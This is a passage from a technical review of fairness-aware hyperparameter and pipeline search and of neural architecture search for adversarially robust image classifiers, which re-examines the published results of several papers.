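Perrone and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the fairness gap each hyperparameter explained. The most important were those that keep the model from fitting the training data too closely, such as the maximum depth of the trees in a random forest or the penalty on large weights in a linear model. The researchers suggest that a model restricted in this way is less able to tell the groups apart. In a linear model, for instance, switching an applicant's recorded sex changes her score by the weight on that column, and a stronger penalty shrinks this weight.

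Perrone and colleagues point out that as the penalty grows without limit, all the weights go to zero and everyone gets the same prediction, which satisfies every group fairness definition they use. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant has no gap in approval rates between groups. Any search that rewards a small gap favours such models to some degree, so it matters how often the returned model makes a positive prediction, as well as how equal the rates are.

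### Early stopping on a weighted score

Cruz and colleagues work mostly at Feedzai, which builds fraud detection systems, and their main case is a model that screens applications to open bank accounts. A false positive is an honest applicant who is refused an account and its line of credit. They therefore compare false positive rates between groups such as age bands. Their measure is the lower rate divided by the higher, which equals 1 when honest applicants in both groups face the same risk of refusal.

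Their method, Fairband, is Hyperband with a different score. It replaces performance with

$$g(\lambda) = \alpha\,\rho(\lambda) + (1-\alpha)\,\phi(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is a candidate, $\rho$ its performance, $\phi$ its fairness, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 unless the user changes it. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Each round of successive halving keeps the candidates with the highest weighted scores. Suppose that after the first round one candidate catches 60 per cent of fraud with a fairness of 0.3, and another catches 55 per cent with a fairness of 0.7. The first would rank higher on fraud detection alone, but the second has the higher weighted score, 0.625 to 0.45. Calculating fairness takes almost no extra computation because it uses the same validation predictions as performance does.

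Fairband is fast because it tries many candidates. With the settings of the original Hyperband paper, it evaluates 128 configurations using the same compute that random search needs for 21. Hyperband assumes that early rankings last, which is less safe for fairness than for accuracy because a half-trained model may not yet have learned the patterns that separate the groups.

Cruz and colleagues chose a weighted sum because the Pareto fronts in their data were mostly convex, although a weighted sum can still miss individual candidates, as it missed the bank's candidate D. They suggest two ways to avoid guessing $\alpha$. A firm that knows what it would pay to spare one more honest applicant in the disadvantaged group can calculate $\alpha$ from that amount. Otherwise, a variant called FB-auto adjusts $\alpha$ during the search, lowering it when the candidates so far perform well but are unfair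 and raising it when they are fair but perform poorly. Bayesian optimisation cannot easily do this, because its surrogate needs a score that keeps the same meaning throughout the search.

The fairness-aware searches found models with 111 per cent higher fairness and 6 per cent lower fraud recall than searches that ignored fairness, for the same amount of training. An earlier paper on the method, *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* by Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), describes a similar pattern on four datasets. The 111 per cent is a relative increase, so the final level of fairness depends on the starting ratio of false positive rates. A ratio of 0.4 would rise to 0.84, but a ratio of 0.2 would rise only to 0.42, and honest people in one group would still be refused more than twice as often as those in the other.

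Fairband and FairBO need the sensitive attribute only to score candidate models during the search, which is a practical advantage for a lender. Methods that adjust the cut-off separately for each group need the attribute for every new applicant, so the lender has to ask for it, and Perrone and colleagues note that using it in a decision may invite legal challenge.

### When to mitigate

So far the search has only tuned ordinary models. The bank could also put mitigation steps in the search space. These can change the training data (for instance by giving more weight to some past loans), the training itself, or the outputs of a finished model. Samad and colleagues report that, in their own earlier work, a technique applied during training cut racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13 per cent and lowered borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20 per cent, without loss of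 accuracy.

Mitigation can take a lot of computation because some methods retrain the model repeatedly with different weights on the errors. If one round of mitigation takes as much computation as ten ordinary training runs, a budget of 110 runs is enough for 110 plain candidates or ten candidates with mitigation. Mitigating every candidate wastes most of the budget on models too inaccurate to be useful. If mitigation is left to the end, it is applied only to a single model chosen for accuracy, and it may work poorly on that model.

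Fair AutoML, a system by Wu and Wang, decides at each step of the search whether to try a new model or to mitigate a promising one it has already trained. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (Simões and Correia, 2026) describes it as an extension of the constrained approach with a "self-adaptive" strategy for deciding whether to apply mitigation during or after training. For the bank, an accurate model with a gap just over the limit would be a natural candidate for mitigation, while an accurate model that already meets the limit would not need it.

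*Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) presents a similarly named system, Fair-AutoML, which builds on Auto-sklearn and treats unfairness as a bug to repair. It narrows the search space before searching and changes its objective during the search.

### Whole pipelines

Simões and Correia object that these methods tune the model and neglect the data. Their own search, built on a system called EDCA, covers the whole pipeline. It can fill in missing values, drop rows, drop columns, and choose and tune the model. A genetic algorithm evolves a population of 25 pipelines, and the fairness-aware version minimises

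$$F = 0.8 \times \frac{\frac{1-\text{MCC}}{2} + (1-\text{TPR})}{2} \;+\; 0.2 \times \frac{\text{DP} + \text{EO} + \text{ABROCA}}{3}.$$

The first fraction measures poor performance. MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth. TPR is the true positive rate, which Simões and Correia include to stop the search from achieving "fairness" with models that predict the negative class for everyone.

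The second fraction averages three gaps: demographic parity (DP), equalised odds (EO) and ABROCA. ABROCA is the area between different groups' curves, each of which plots the model's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cut-off moves. Each gap is the largest difference between any two groups, where the groups are all combinations of the sensitive attributes, such as women over 60 of a particular race. The weight of 0.8 came from preliminary experiments.

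They compared this with a baseline search that minimises the first fraction alone. Both had the same search space and 30 minutes per search. The datasets were Adult, a set of 30,000 credit card customers and a set of 45,211 people whom a Portuguese bank contacted in a marketing campaign. They ran each setup 30 times with five-fold cross-validation, which produced 150 pipelines per dataset, and scored each pipeline on test data that was not used in its search.

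Average fairness improved by 14.5 per cent, predictive performance fell by 9.4 per cent, and the pipelines used 35.7 per cent less data. The fairness-aware search also chose simpler models, such as logistic regression, more often than the baseline, which mostly chose large ensembles. The results for individual datasets are less encouraging than the overall figures.

| Change from baseline | Adult | Credit card | Bank marketing |
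|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | −4.2% | −30.3% | −28.5% |
| Equalised odds gap | −1.4% | −25.6% | −13.3% |
| ABROCA | +7.6% | −3.8% | +5.1% |
| MCC | −3.8% | −20.4% | −11.8% |
| True positive rate | −4.9% | −28.6% | −19.0% |

The nine fairness changes average a 10.5 per cent improvement, and the six performance changes average a 14.8 per cent loss, with all changes weighted equally. In the published headline figures, the gain (14.5 per cent) is instead larger than the loss (9.4 per cent). The published loss matches a different table, which keeps only the best of the five pipelines from each run, but the published gain matches neither table.

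On Adult, the equalised odds gap falls from 0.99 to 0.97. A gap of 0.99 means that one group has a rate close to 100 per cent and another a rate close to zero. The groups are defined by age, race and sex together, so some contain very few people. A group with one high earner in the test data has a true positive rate of either 0 or 100 per cent. With groups this small, the gap is close to its maximum for almost any model, and the search can do little to reduce it. ABROCA gets worse on two of the three datasets, although it is part of the objective.

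The fall in the true positive rate raises the question of how far the smaller parity gaps come from making fewer positive predictions. Simões and Correia give no rates of positive prediction, but their averages allow an estimate. The F1 score, which they do give, is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of predicted and actual positives. If $\pi$ is the share of actual positives, the share of positive predictions is therefore

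$$\pi\left(\frac{2 \times \text{TPR}}{\text{F1}} - 1\right).$$

On the credit card data, $\pi$ is 0.221. The baseline has a true positive rate of 0.37 and an F1 of 0.48, which implies positive predictions for about 12.0 per cent of people. The fairness-aware search has a true positive rate of 0.26 and an F1 of 0.36, which implies 9.8 per cent, a relative fall of 18 per cent. The same calculation gives a fall of about 16 per cent on the marketing data, from 8.7 to 7.3 per cent, and of about 4 per cent on Adult, though that last change is small enough to be due to rounding.

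If a model cut every group's rate of positive predictions by 18 per cent, the demographic parity gap would also shrink by 18 per cent, even though the ratios between the groups' rates would not change. The gap on the credit card data actually fell by 30 per cent. On this rough estimate, making fewer positive predictions could account for more than half of the parity gain on the credit card and marketing data, and perhaps all of the small gain on Adult. Confirming this would require the rates for each group.

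A positive prediction means something different in each dataset, and it never means a loan approval. On Adult it means a high income, and on the marketing data it means that a customer will take up the offer. On the credit card data it almost certainly means a default, since 22 per cent of customers are positive. The fairness-aware models there catch 26 of every 100 defaulters instead of 37, so a lender who used them to get a smaller gap would miss more defaults rather than refuse more people.

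A further problem appears when the test results go back into the search's own formula. Because $F$ is a weighted sum of averages, the average scores are enough to calculate it. On the credit card data, the baseline gets

$$0.8 \times \frac{0.30 + 0.63}{2} + 0.2 \times \frac{0.49 + 0.91 + 0.85}{3} \approx 0.52,$$

and the fairness-aware search gets about 0.55. Lower is better, so the search that ignored fairness did better on the fairness-aware objective. The same is true on Adult (0.34 against 0.35) and on the marketing data (0.41 against 0.44). The fairness-aware pipelines do have smaller parity gaps, but someone who accepted the 0.8 and 0.2 weights should prefer the baseline's pipelines. One likely cause is noise in the fairness scores of small groups, which can lead a search to pick pipelines that only looked fair on the validation data.

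Simões and Correia credit part of the fairness gain to using less data, which they think helps balance the dataset. Their figures give little support to this explanation, because the smallest group within each sensitive attribute made up the same share of the rows after selection as before. Both setups could also drop rows and columns, so the comparison does not separate the effect of dropping data from that of the new objective. An experiment with data selection switched off would separate the two effects.

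### Flipping the sensitive attribute

*FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) considers only random forests and returns a Pareto front instead of one pipeline. It tunes the forest together with one change to the training data. In a chosen share of the rows, between 10 and 100 per cent, it flips the sensitive attribute, so that some women are recorded as men and some men as women. It leaves the test data unchanged.

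Randomly flipping values in the sex column makes it less informative. Flipping half the rows makes the recorded sex independent of the real one, so the forest gains nothing from using it. Flipping more than half makes the column informative again but reverses its meaning, so the forest applies what it learned about men to women. Other columns correlated with sex, such as occupation, are unchanged and can still reveal it.

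An evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, searches over the flip share and five settings of the forest, with accuracy and the demographic parity gap as its two objectives. It evolves 50 candidates over 25 generations, which takes about ten minutes on a 32-processor machine.

d'Alosio and Moussa compared FairRF with 26 alternatives in 11 scenarios, each a dataset with one or more sensitive attributes, and repeated every experiment 20 times. FairRF had the smallest parity gap in seven of the eight scenarios with a single attribute. These are averages over the eight:

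| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned logistic regression | 0.787 | 0.169 |
| Tuned random forest | 0.781 | 0.137 |
| Random search in FairRF's space | 0.779 | 0.122 |
| FairRF | 0.789 | 0.104 |

FairRF reduced the gap by 24 per cent compared with the tuned random forest and was slightly more accurate. Random search in the same space achieved nearly half that reduction, so both the flipping step and the evolutionary algorithm seem to matter. The paper reports larger percentages, such as a 63 per cent improvement over logistic regression, because it divides by FairRF's own gap. The usual method, dividing by logistic regression's gap, gives 39 per cent.

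The FairRF scores are averages over each Pareto front, so they do not describe any single model that the bank could deploy. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the search scores candidates on validation data or test data. If it used the test data, the results are too optimistic. For every base classifier, recall equals accuracy, which happens when recall is averaged over both classes, weighted by class size. FairRF's recall does not follow this pattern, so it was probably calculated differently. The recall figures therefore cannot show whether FairRF makes fewer positive predictions.

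FairRF had mixed results against specialised mitigation methods. d'Alosio and Moussa pooled the results of all methods and counted how often each method appeared on the joint Pareto front. Reweighting the training rows for a logistic regression did best on demographic parity, while adjusting the outputs of a random forest did best on average odds, a measure related to equalised odds. FairRF was more consistent across fairness measures when performance was measured by accuracy or MCC.

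For combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, FairRF beat FairHOME, the leading method in the comparison, on every pair of measures. One of those measures, "average" parity, has an odd formula. As printed, it is the mean rate of positive predictions across the groups, and lower values count as fairer. If the code follows the formula, a model that makes no positive predictions gets a perfect score on this measure.

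### Network architectures for face recognition

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) extended the search for fairer models to neural networks. The usual practice is to pick the most accurate architecture and then try to reduce its bias, but they asked whether the architecture itself contributed to the bias.

Their task was face identification, in which a system searches a gallery for the person in a photograph. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the result is an error if the nearest other image belongs to someone else. An image's rank is the number of images of other people that lie closer to it than the right match, so a rank of zero is a success. The main fairness measure, rank disparity, is the difference between the average ranks of men and women, as the datasets label them.

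They began with 355 training runs covering 29 architectures, each with several combinations of loss function, optimiser and learning rate. They trained the models on gender-balanced parts of two datasets of celebrity photographs, CelebA (more than 200,000 images) and VGGFace2 (3.1 million). Among reasonably accurate models, error and rank disparity were only weakly correlated (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2), so choosing the most accurate network does little to ensure a fair one. The number of parameters was not significantly correlated with fairness.

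The Dual Path Network (DPN) had the lowest error on both datasets, and Dooley and colleagues built their search space around it. They replaced its repeating block with three operations, each chosen from nine kinds of convolution, which gives $9^3 = 729$ architectures. They also searched over the loss function, optimiser and learning rate. For the search, they used SMAC, a Bayesian optimisation program, with error and rank disparity as two objectives, and Hyperband to stop weak candidates after 25 of 100 passes through the data. The experiments took 88,493 hours on graphics processors, or about ten years on a single one.

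The search produced three new networks on CelebA and one on VGGFace2. Dooley and colleagues retrained each three times and compared them with the best existing networks, with and without three mitigation methods. "Flipped" changes some training labels in the group that the model recognises better. "Angular" makes the training loss stricter for the disadvantaged group, and SensitiveNets is designed to remove sensitive information from the network's output. The tables show some of the results for each dataset, with error in per cent followed by rank disparity. Networks whose names begin with SMAC come from the search.

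| VGGFace2 | SMAC_301 | DPN | ReXNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 3.66; 0.23 | 3.56; 0.27 | 4.09; 0.27 |
| Flipped | 4.95; 0.18 | 5.87; 0.32 | 5.73; 0.45 |
| Angular | 4.14; 0.25 | 6.06; 0.36 | 5.47; 0.26 |
| SensitiveNets | 6.20; 0.41 | 4.76; 0.34 | 4.75; 0.25 |

| CelebA | SMAC_000 | SMAC_010 | SMAC_680 | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 3.25; 2.18 | 4.14; 2.27 | 3.22; 1.96 | 11.30; 4.60 |
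| Flipped | 5.20; 0.03 | 12.27; 5.46 | 12.42; 4.50 | 13.56; 2.70 |
| Angular | 3.45; 2.28 | 4.50; 2.50 | 3.80; 4.16 | 9.90; 5.60 |
| SensitiveNets | 3.45; 2.18 | 3.99; 2.12 | 3.29; 2.09 | 9.10; 3.00 |

Even without mitigation, the searched networks had lower error and disparity than nearly all the mitigated versions of existing networks. The mitigation methods often made results worse. For example, all three raised both the error and the disparity of DPN.

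The advantage on VGGFace2 is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. In the figures above, plain DPN has a slightly lower error than SMAC_301, so neither dominates. Elsewhere the paper mostly gives DPN's error as 3.98, and with that figure SMAC_301 dominates. The margin over ArcFace on CelebA is also uncertain, because the paper gives ArcFace's error as 4.35 per cent in the text and 11.30 per cent in the table.

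With flipped labels, SMAC_000 had a rank disparity of only 0.03. But flipping labels more than doubled the disparity of the other two networks and made their error roughly three times as high or higher. A team that combined search with label flipping would have to test the result for each network.

The trained networks also did well on photographs from other datasets. On the standard test set Labeled Faces in the Wild, SMAC_301 was 96.6 per cent accurate, compared with 93.0 per cent for the best DPN. On AgeDB, which contains people of widely different ages, the figures were 80.0 and 71.9 per cent. Although the search had considered only gender, the new networks were on the Pareto front for all five fairness measures when Dooley and colleagues compared racial groups on another dataset. Fairness across age groups on AgeDB also improved, but SMAC_301's accuracy still differed by up to 18.8 percentage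 points between groups, compared with 21.1 for the DPN with the smallest difference.

To see what had changed inside the network, Dooley and colleagues trained a small classifier to guess a person's gender from the last layer. It was right 70 per cent of the time for SMAC_301 and 86 to 91 per cent for versions of DPN. SMAC_301, the searched network, seems to carry less information about gender, which fits Perrone and colleagues' explanation for restrained models on tabular data.

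The architecture's contribution to the gain is less certain. The search could pick any learning rate within a range, and its networks used values such as 0.28 and 0.32 with one common optimiser. The existing networks used only their published default and a fixed alternative, which was 0.1 for that optimiser. Part of the gain could therefore come from better tuning. Giving the original DPN the same tuning budget, with its architecture held fixed, would separate the two effects.

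The choice of search method needs a similar check. Two other multi-objective methods found networks with rank disparities of 0.41 and 0.60, compared with 0.23 for SMAC_301. But Dooley and colleagues ran one main search per dataset, so chance may explain some of the difference.

It is unclear whether an independent group has reproduced these results. Das and Dooley applied architecture search to fairness on tabular data in 2023, but Dooley also co-wrote the original paper. Dooley and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets or to deployed systems, and that lower bias is not in itself a reason to use face recognition.

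## Searching for network architectures that resist attack

A search for fairer networks can calculate the fairness gap from the same predictions it uses for accuracy. Robust accuracy takes more work to measure, because the search has to attack each candidate and often has to train it to resist attack first. If the bank used a network to read scanned payslips, a borrower might alter the shading of a scan too slightly for a loan officer to notice, but enough to make the network read a 1 as a 7.

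Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Under the usual threat model, the attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which researchers write as 8/255.

### The cost of each candidate

The standard attack for adversarial training is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the loss. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeats. With seven steps, each training update needs seven gradient calculations to build the attacked images and one more to adjust the weights, so adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

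In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 6,466 small networks this way, three times each on three datasets. This took about 107,000 GPU hours, or 1.8 hours per training run. At that rate, a modest search that trains 150 candidates once each would take eleven days on one GPU, and larger networks would take longer.

*Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) combines three ways to reduce the computation the search needs. Candidates inherit their weights from one large network that has already had adversarial training. The search scores them on part of the validation set, and a surrogate model predicts how they would score on all of it. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of architecture search, also describes "zero-shot" methods, which skip training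 and score each network by a quantity that correlates with its final accuracy.

A fast search can still return a network that performs poorly under attack. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier method, E2RNAS, that finished in less than a day on one processor. Its network classified only 6 to 11 per cent of images correctly under the PGD attack, about the same as the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes.

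### How a weak attack inflates robust accuracy

The cheapest common attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full permitted size $\varepsilon$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\right).$$

FGSM assumes that the loss rises linearly from the original image $x$ to the edge of the permitted range. Suppose a network reads a payslip correctly when the shading shifts by 0 or 8, but misreads it at any shift between 3 and 5. FGSM tests only the shift of 8, where the network is correct, so the image counts as safe. PGD with steps of 2 also tests a shift of 4 and finds the mistake.

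The network in this example shows gradient masking, where the gradient at the image is a poor guide to where the mistakes lie. The gradient can also be so close to zero that its sign is mostly rounding error, and then PGD may fail as well. In both cases, an attacker can still find the wrong answers with a different search method. An architecture search that rewards accuracy under one attack that needs little compute cannot distinguish a network with few wrong answers near each image from one whose wrong answers that attack misses, so it may select the second kind.

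The usual remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks described in *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026). Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and each tries to increase a different loss function. The third, FAB, also follows gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so hidden gradients do not stop it. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. If one attack fools the network on 40 of 100 images and another on 30, with 20 images in common, and the other two attacks fool it on no further images, robust accuracy is 50 per cent.

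AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is much tighter than a single attack's, and AutoAttack needs no tuning for each network. Running it on every candidate would take a lot of computation, so a sensible compromise is to search with a faster attack and run AutoAttack on the finalists. In Valentim and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack's last two attacks lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. They conclude that the two APGD attacks would have been enough, but Square Attack, one of the last two, matters most for networks with hidden gradients, which nobody can identify beforehand.

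### Sampling from a shared network

*When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) presented RobNet, an early search for robust architectures. RobNet trains one large network, the supernet, that contains every candidate. Each candidate stacks copies of a cell with 14 possible connections. Each connection can apply a convolution, pass its input through unchanged, do both or do neither, which gives about 270 million possible cells.

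For every batch of training images, the program switches off a random selection of these operations, which leaves a smaller network. It attacks the images with seven-step PGD aimed at that network, and updates only the weights that the network uses. After enough batches, the shared weights work tolerably in many of these smaller networks.

Guo and colleagues then sampled 1,000 architectures, each with weights inherited from the supernet. Because those weights are a compromise among all candidates, the researchers adversarially trained each sample for three more passes through the data, which raised robust accuracy considerably. This added 3,000 passes to the supernet's own training, whereas training each sample from scratch for 50 passes, as Wu and colleagues later did with their networks, would have taken 50,000.

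The sampled architectures had an average accuracy of 50.3 per cent under PGD, but many fell far below that. Robust accuracy rose with density, the share of possible connections that the cell uses. A simple linear classifier could tell the best 300 architectures from the worst 300 with 98.7 per cent accuracy, and almost every connection counted in favour of robustness. That figure overstates how predictable robustness is, because the researchers tested the classifier on the same 600 architectures they had fitted it to and left out the 400 in the middle. Part of the density effect could also be due to size, since denser cells tend to have more convolutions and so more parameters. Cells with few convolutions were more robust when these were between consecutive nodes instead of on connections that skip nodes.

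In a second search, each cell could have its own design. This space is too large to sample well, so Guo and colleagues looked for a way to identify vulnerable architectures with little computation. For each cell, they calculated a matrix that relates the features entering the cell to those leaving it, and compared the matrix for a clean image with the matrix for the attacked version. In 50 sampled networks, larger differences in the deeper cells correlated with larger drops in accuracy under attack. The search therefore rejected architectures with a large difference before training them further. It produced a network called RobNet-free.

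The table compares some of the networks on CIFAR-10 after the same adversarial training. The last column is accuracy under PGD with 100 steps.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (hand-designed) | 36.5 | 86.4% | 46.9% |
| DenseNet-121 (hand-designed) | 7.0 | 82.7% | 47.5% |
| RobNet-large | 6.9 | 78.6% | 49.2% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.4 | 85.7% | 50.3% |
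| RobNet-free | 5.5 | 82.8% | 52.6% |

RobNet-free beat the best hand-designed network by 5 points with fewer parameters. On other datasets, its lead over the hand-designed ResNet-50 ranged from about 8 points on photographs of house numbers to less than 2 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The tests did not include AutoAttack, which appeared the following year, so the true figures are probably lower.

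Later researchers found random sampling from a supernet less reliable. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) trained a supernet with more than $10^{19}$ sub-networks, picking some at random in each round. Of the 2,000 sub-networks they evaluated, even the most accurate was about 13 per cent less accurate than a ResNet-50 given its own adversarial training. They got much better results by training the largest network first, using it as a teacher for smaller ones, and varying the width, the depth and the size of the internal layers in three successive stages. The sub-networks then need no further training, so a firm can take one for each type of device. RobNet's samples did need extra training, which suggests that it had the same weakness in 2019.

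### Adding a robustness term to gradient-based search

A supernet also makes it possible to choose the architecture by gradient descent. In DARTS, the best-known method of this kind, every connection holds a weighted mixture of all the operations it could have. If $o_k$ is the $k$-th operation and $\alpha_k$ its adjustable score, the connection calculates

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{k} \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha_j}}\; o_k(x).$$

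The scores are ordinary numbers, so the search can adjust them step by step to lower the validation loss, alternating with updates to the network's weights. At the end, it keeps the operations with the highest scores. For example, a connection that is 60 per cent convolution, 30 per cent copy and 10 per cent pooling becomes a convolution.

AdvRush, by Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, adds a term that penalises architectures whose loss curves sharply as the image changes. In outline, the search solves

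$$\min_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\left(w^{*}(\alpha), \alpha\right) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\lambda_{\max}\left(H(x)\right)\right],$$

where $H(x)$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss bends in its most curved direction. For a small change $r$ to the image,

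$$\mathcal{L}(x + r) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)^{\top} r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H(x)\, r,$$

and the last term is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\lVert r \rVert^2$. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is small, an attacker gains little from curvature. The penalty does not limit the middle term, however, so a loss that rises steeply in a straight line would pass.

The full Hessian of even a small photograph has millions of entries. A search can estimate the curvature more cheaply by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance $h$ away, in a direction $z$ of length 1:

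$$\frac{\left\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x + hz) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x) \right\rVert}{h}.$$

If the gradient changes by 0.3 over a distance of 0.1, the estimate is 3. If it changes by 0.05 over the same distance, the estimate is 0.5. Computing the estimate takes two gradient calculations and doesn't require running an attack.

*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) justifies the penalty on the grounds that a sharply curved loss is more sensitive to changes in the input, so attacks succeed more easily. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested this on 6,466 normally trained networks. The Hessian measure ranked the networks well for FGSM and for very small changes to the image, but not for larger changes, especially under APGD. This is not surprising, since curvature at one point is local information and predicts less about the loss further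 away.

*Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (Dong, 2020) presents RACL, which directly constrains the architecture scores to reduce the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is 2, a change of 0.03 in the input changes the output by at most 0.06. Unlike curvature, the Lipschitz constant also accounts for steep, straight slopes.

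After adversarial training, AdvRush's network reached 50.04 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 53.07 per cent under 20-step PGD. In their supplement, Mok and colleagues repeated the adversarial training with a different weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and compared several networks under 20-step PGD.

| Network | How researchers chose the architecture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
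| ResNet-18 | By hand | 47.1% |
| P-DARTS | Search for accuracy | 50.1% |
| RobNet-free | Search for robustness | 50.4% |
| DenseNet | By hand | 51.2% |
| RACL | Search for robustness | 52.8% |
| DARTS | Search for accuracy | 53.1% |
| AdvRush | Search for robustness | 54.6% |

AdvRush came first, but plain DARTS was only 1.5 points behind and slightly ahead of RACL. DenseNet beat RobNet-free here, but RobNet-free was ahead by almost 5 points in Guo and colleagues' comparison, which used the same kind of attack. In both papers, the team's own network came first. Changing the training settings evidently reversed the order of two networks, so a lead of one or two points in a single comparison is weak evidence that an architecture is more robust.

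Mok and colleagues also report a DARTS variant they call "PGD search", which presumably includes attacked images in the search. Its network reached only 46.9 per cent, 5 points below plain DARTS, so optimising against an attack during the search does not guarantee a more robust network.

### Evolving networks without adversarial training

Valentim and colleagues object that adversarial training during a search conceals what the architecture contributes. NERO-Net, their evolutionary search, trains every candidate normally and measures how well it withstands FGSM. The fitness that evolution tries to raise is

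$$F_{\beta} = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \times A}{C + \beta^2 A},$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct after the attack. This is a weighted harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. With $\beta = 4$, the value they used, a network with $C = 0.90$ and $A = 0.05$ scores only 0.45. The best network of the search had $C = 0.875$ and $A = 0.333$, for a fitness of 0.798. At that point, one point of clean accuracy is worth about 2.3 points of post-attack accuracy, so the search leans towards clean accuracy once a network has some resistance.

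Because $A$ counts only images that the network got right before the attack, a network that labels every photograph "cat" can score 100 per cent, since it is right about the cats and its label never changes. Evolution produced networks like this in early experiments, much as a search for a small fairness gap can produce a lending model that refuses every applicant. NERO-Net now penalises any network that gives one label to more than 90 per cent of images. It also ignores attacks until the population's average clean accuracy reaches 80 per cent.

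The researchers used FGSM to evaluate candidates during the search, although they knew that it overstates robustness. Without adversarial training, a stronger attack would probably reduce every candidate's accuracy to near zero, and evolution would have no useful differences to select on.

They ran the search five times. Each run started from NSGA-Net, an architecture that an earlier search had found, and from mutated copies of it. Each run evaluated 400 candidates, with 10 to 30 minutes of training per candidate. They then trained the best network and NSGA-Net for longer, both normally and adversarially. The table shows clean accuracy, followed by the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under each attack.

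| | NSGA-Net, normal training | NERO-Net, normal training | NSGA-Net, adversarial training | NERO-Net, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.6% | 93.5% | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| FGSM | 39.7% | 47.9% | 64.9% | 60.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 0.1% | 50.8% | 44.7% |
| AutoAttack | – | – | 47.1% | 40.4% |

With normal training, evolution gained 8 points on the attack it had optimised for and almost none on PGD. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that it would be misleading to call the network robust. After adversarial training, the starting network did better than the evolved one on every attack in the table. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy as usually defined, as a share of all images, is 34 per cent for NERO-Net and 40 per cent for NSGA-Net.

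They suggest that NERO-Net, which has 26.7 million parameters to NSGA-Net's 3.4 million, may need more data and longer training, and that the shared training settings may suit small networks better. Both explanations are plausible but untested. NERO-Net did outperform NSGA-Net by 10 points under a threat model that limits the total size of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel.

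### Two complete benchmarks

A search normally evaluates only some of the candidates, so nobody can tell how close its result is to the best one. Two teams solved this problem by evaluating an entire search space, NAS-Bench-201. Each cell in this space has six connections with five possible operations each, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, of which 6,466 are distinct. Anyone can now simulate a search on these networks by looking up the results.

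Jung and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack on networks that had received normal training on three datasets. Architecture made a large difference. Among 408 networks with exactly the same number of parameters, accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the attacks, ranged from about 20 to 41 per cent. The average includes very weak attacks, some of which change each pixel by at most a tenth of one colour level, so these networks are far less robust than 41 per cent might suggest.

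They then ran several search methods, each with up to 300 candidates, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Local search, which starts from one architecture and moves to better neighbours, did best. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 1/255, an eighth of the usual size.

| | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network for each attack | 69.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% |
| Local search, scored by FGSM | 69.1% | 48.3% | 23.2% |
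| Random search, scored by FGSM | 67.3% | 46.2% | 20.9% |
| Local search, scored by clean accuracy | 64.0% | 41.2% | 18.7% |

When local search scored networks by their accuracy under FGSM, its result was within 0.2 points of the best possible under that attack but 31 points below the best under APGD, a stronger attack. Scoring by FGSM still gave better results under all three attacks than scoring by clean accuracy. The best network under APGD may have poor clean accuracy, which would make it unsuitable for a bank.

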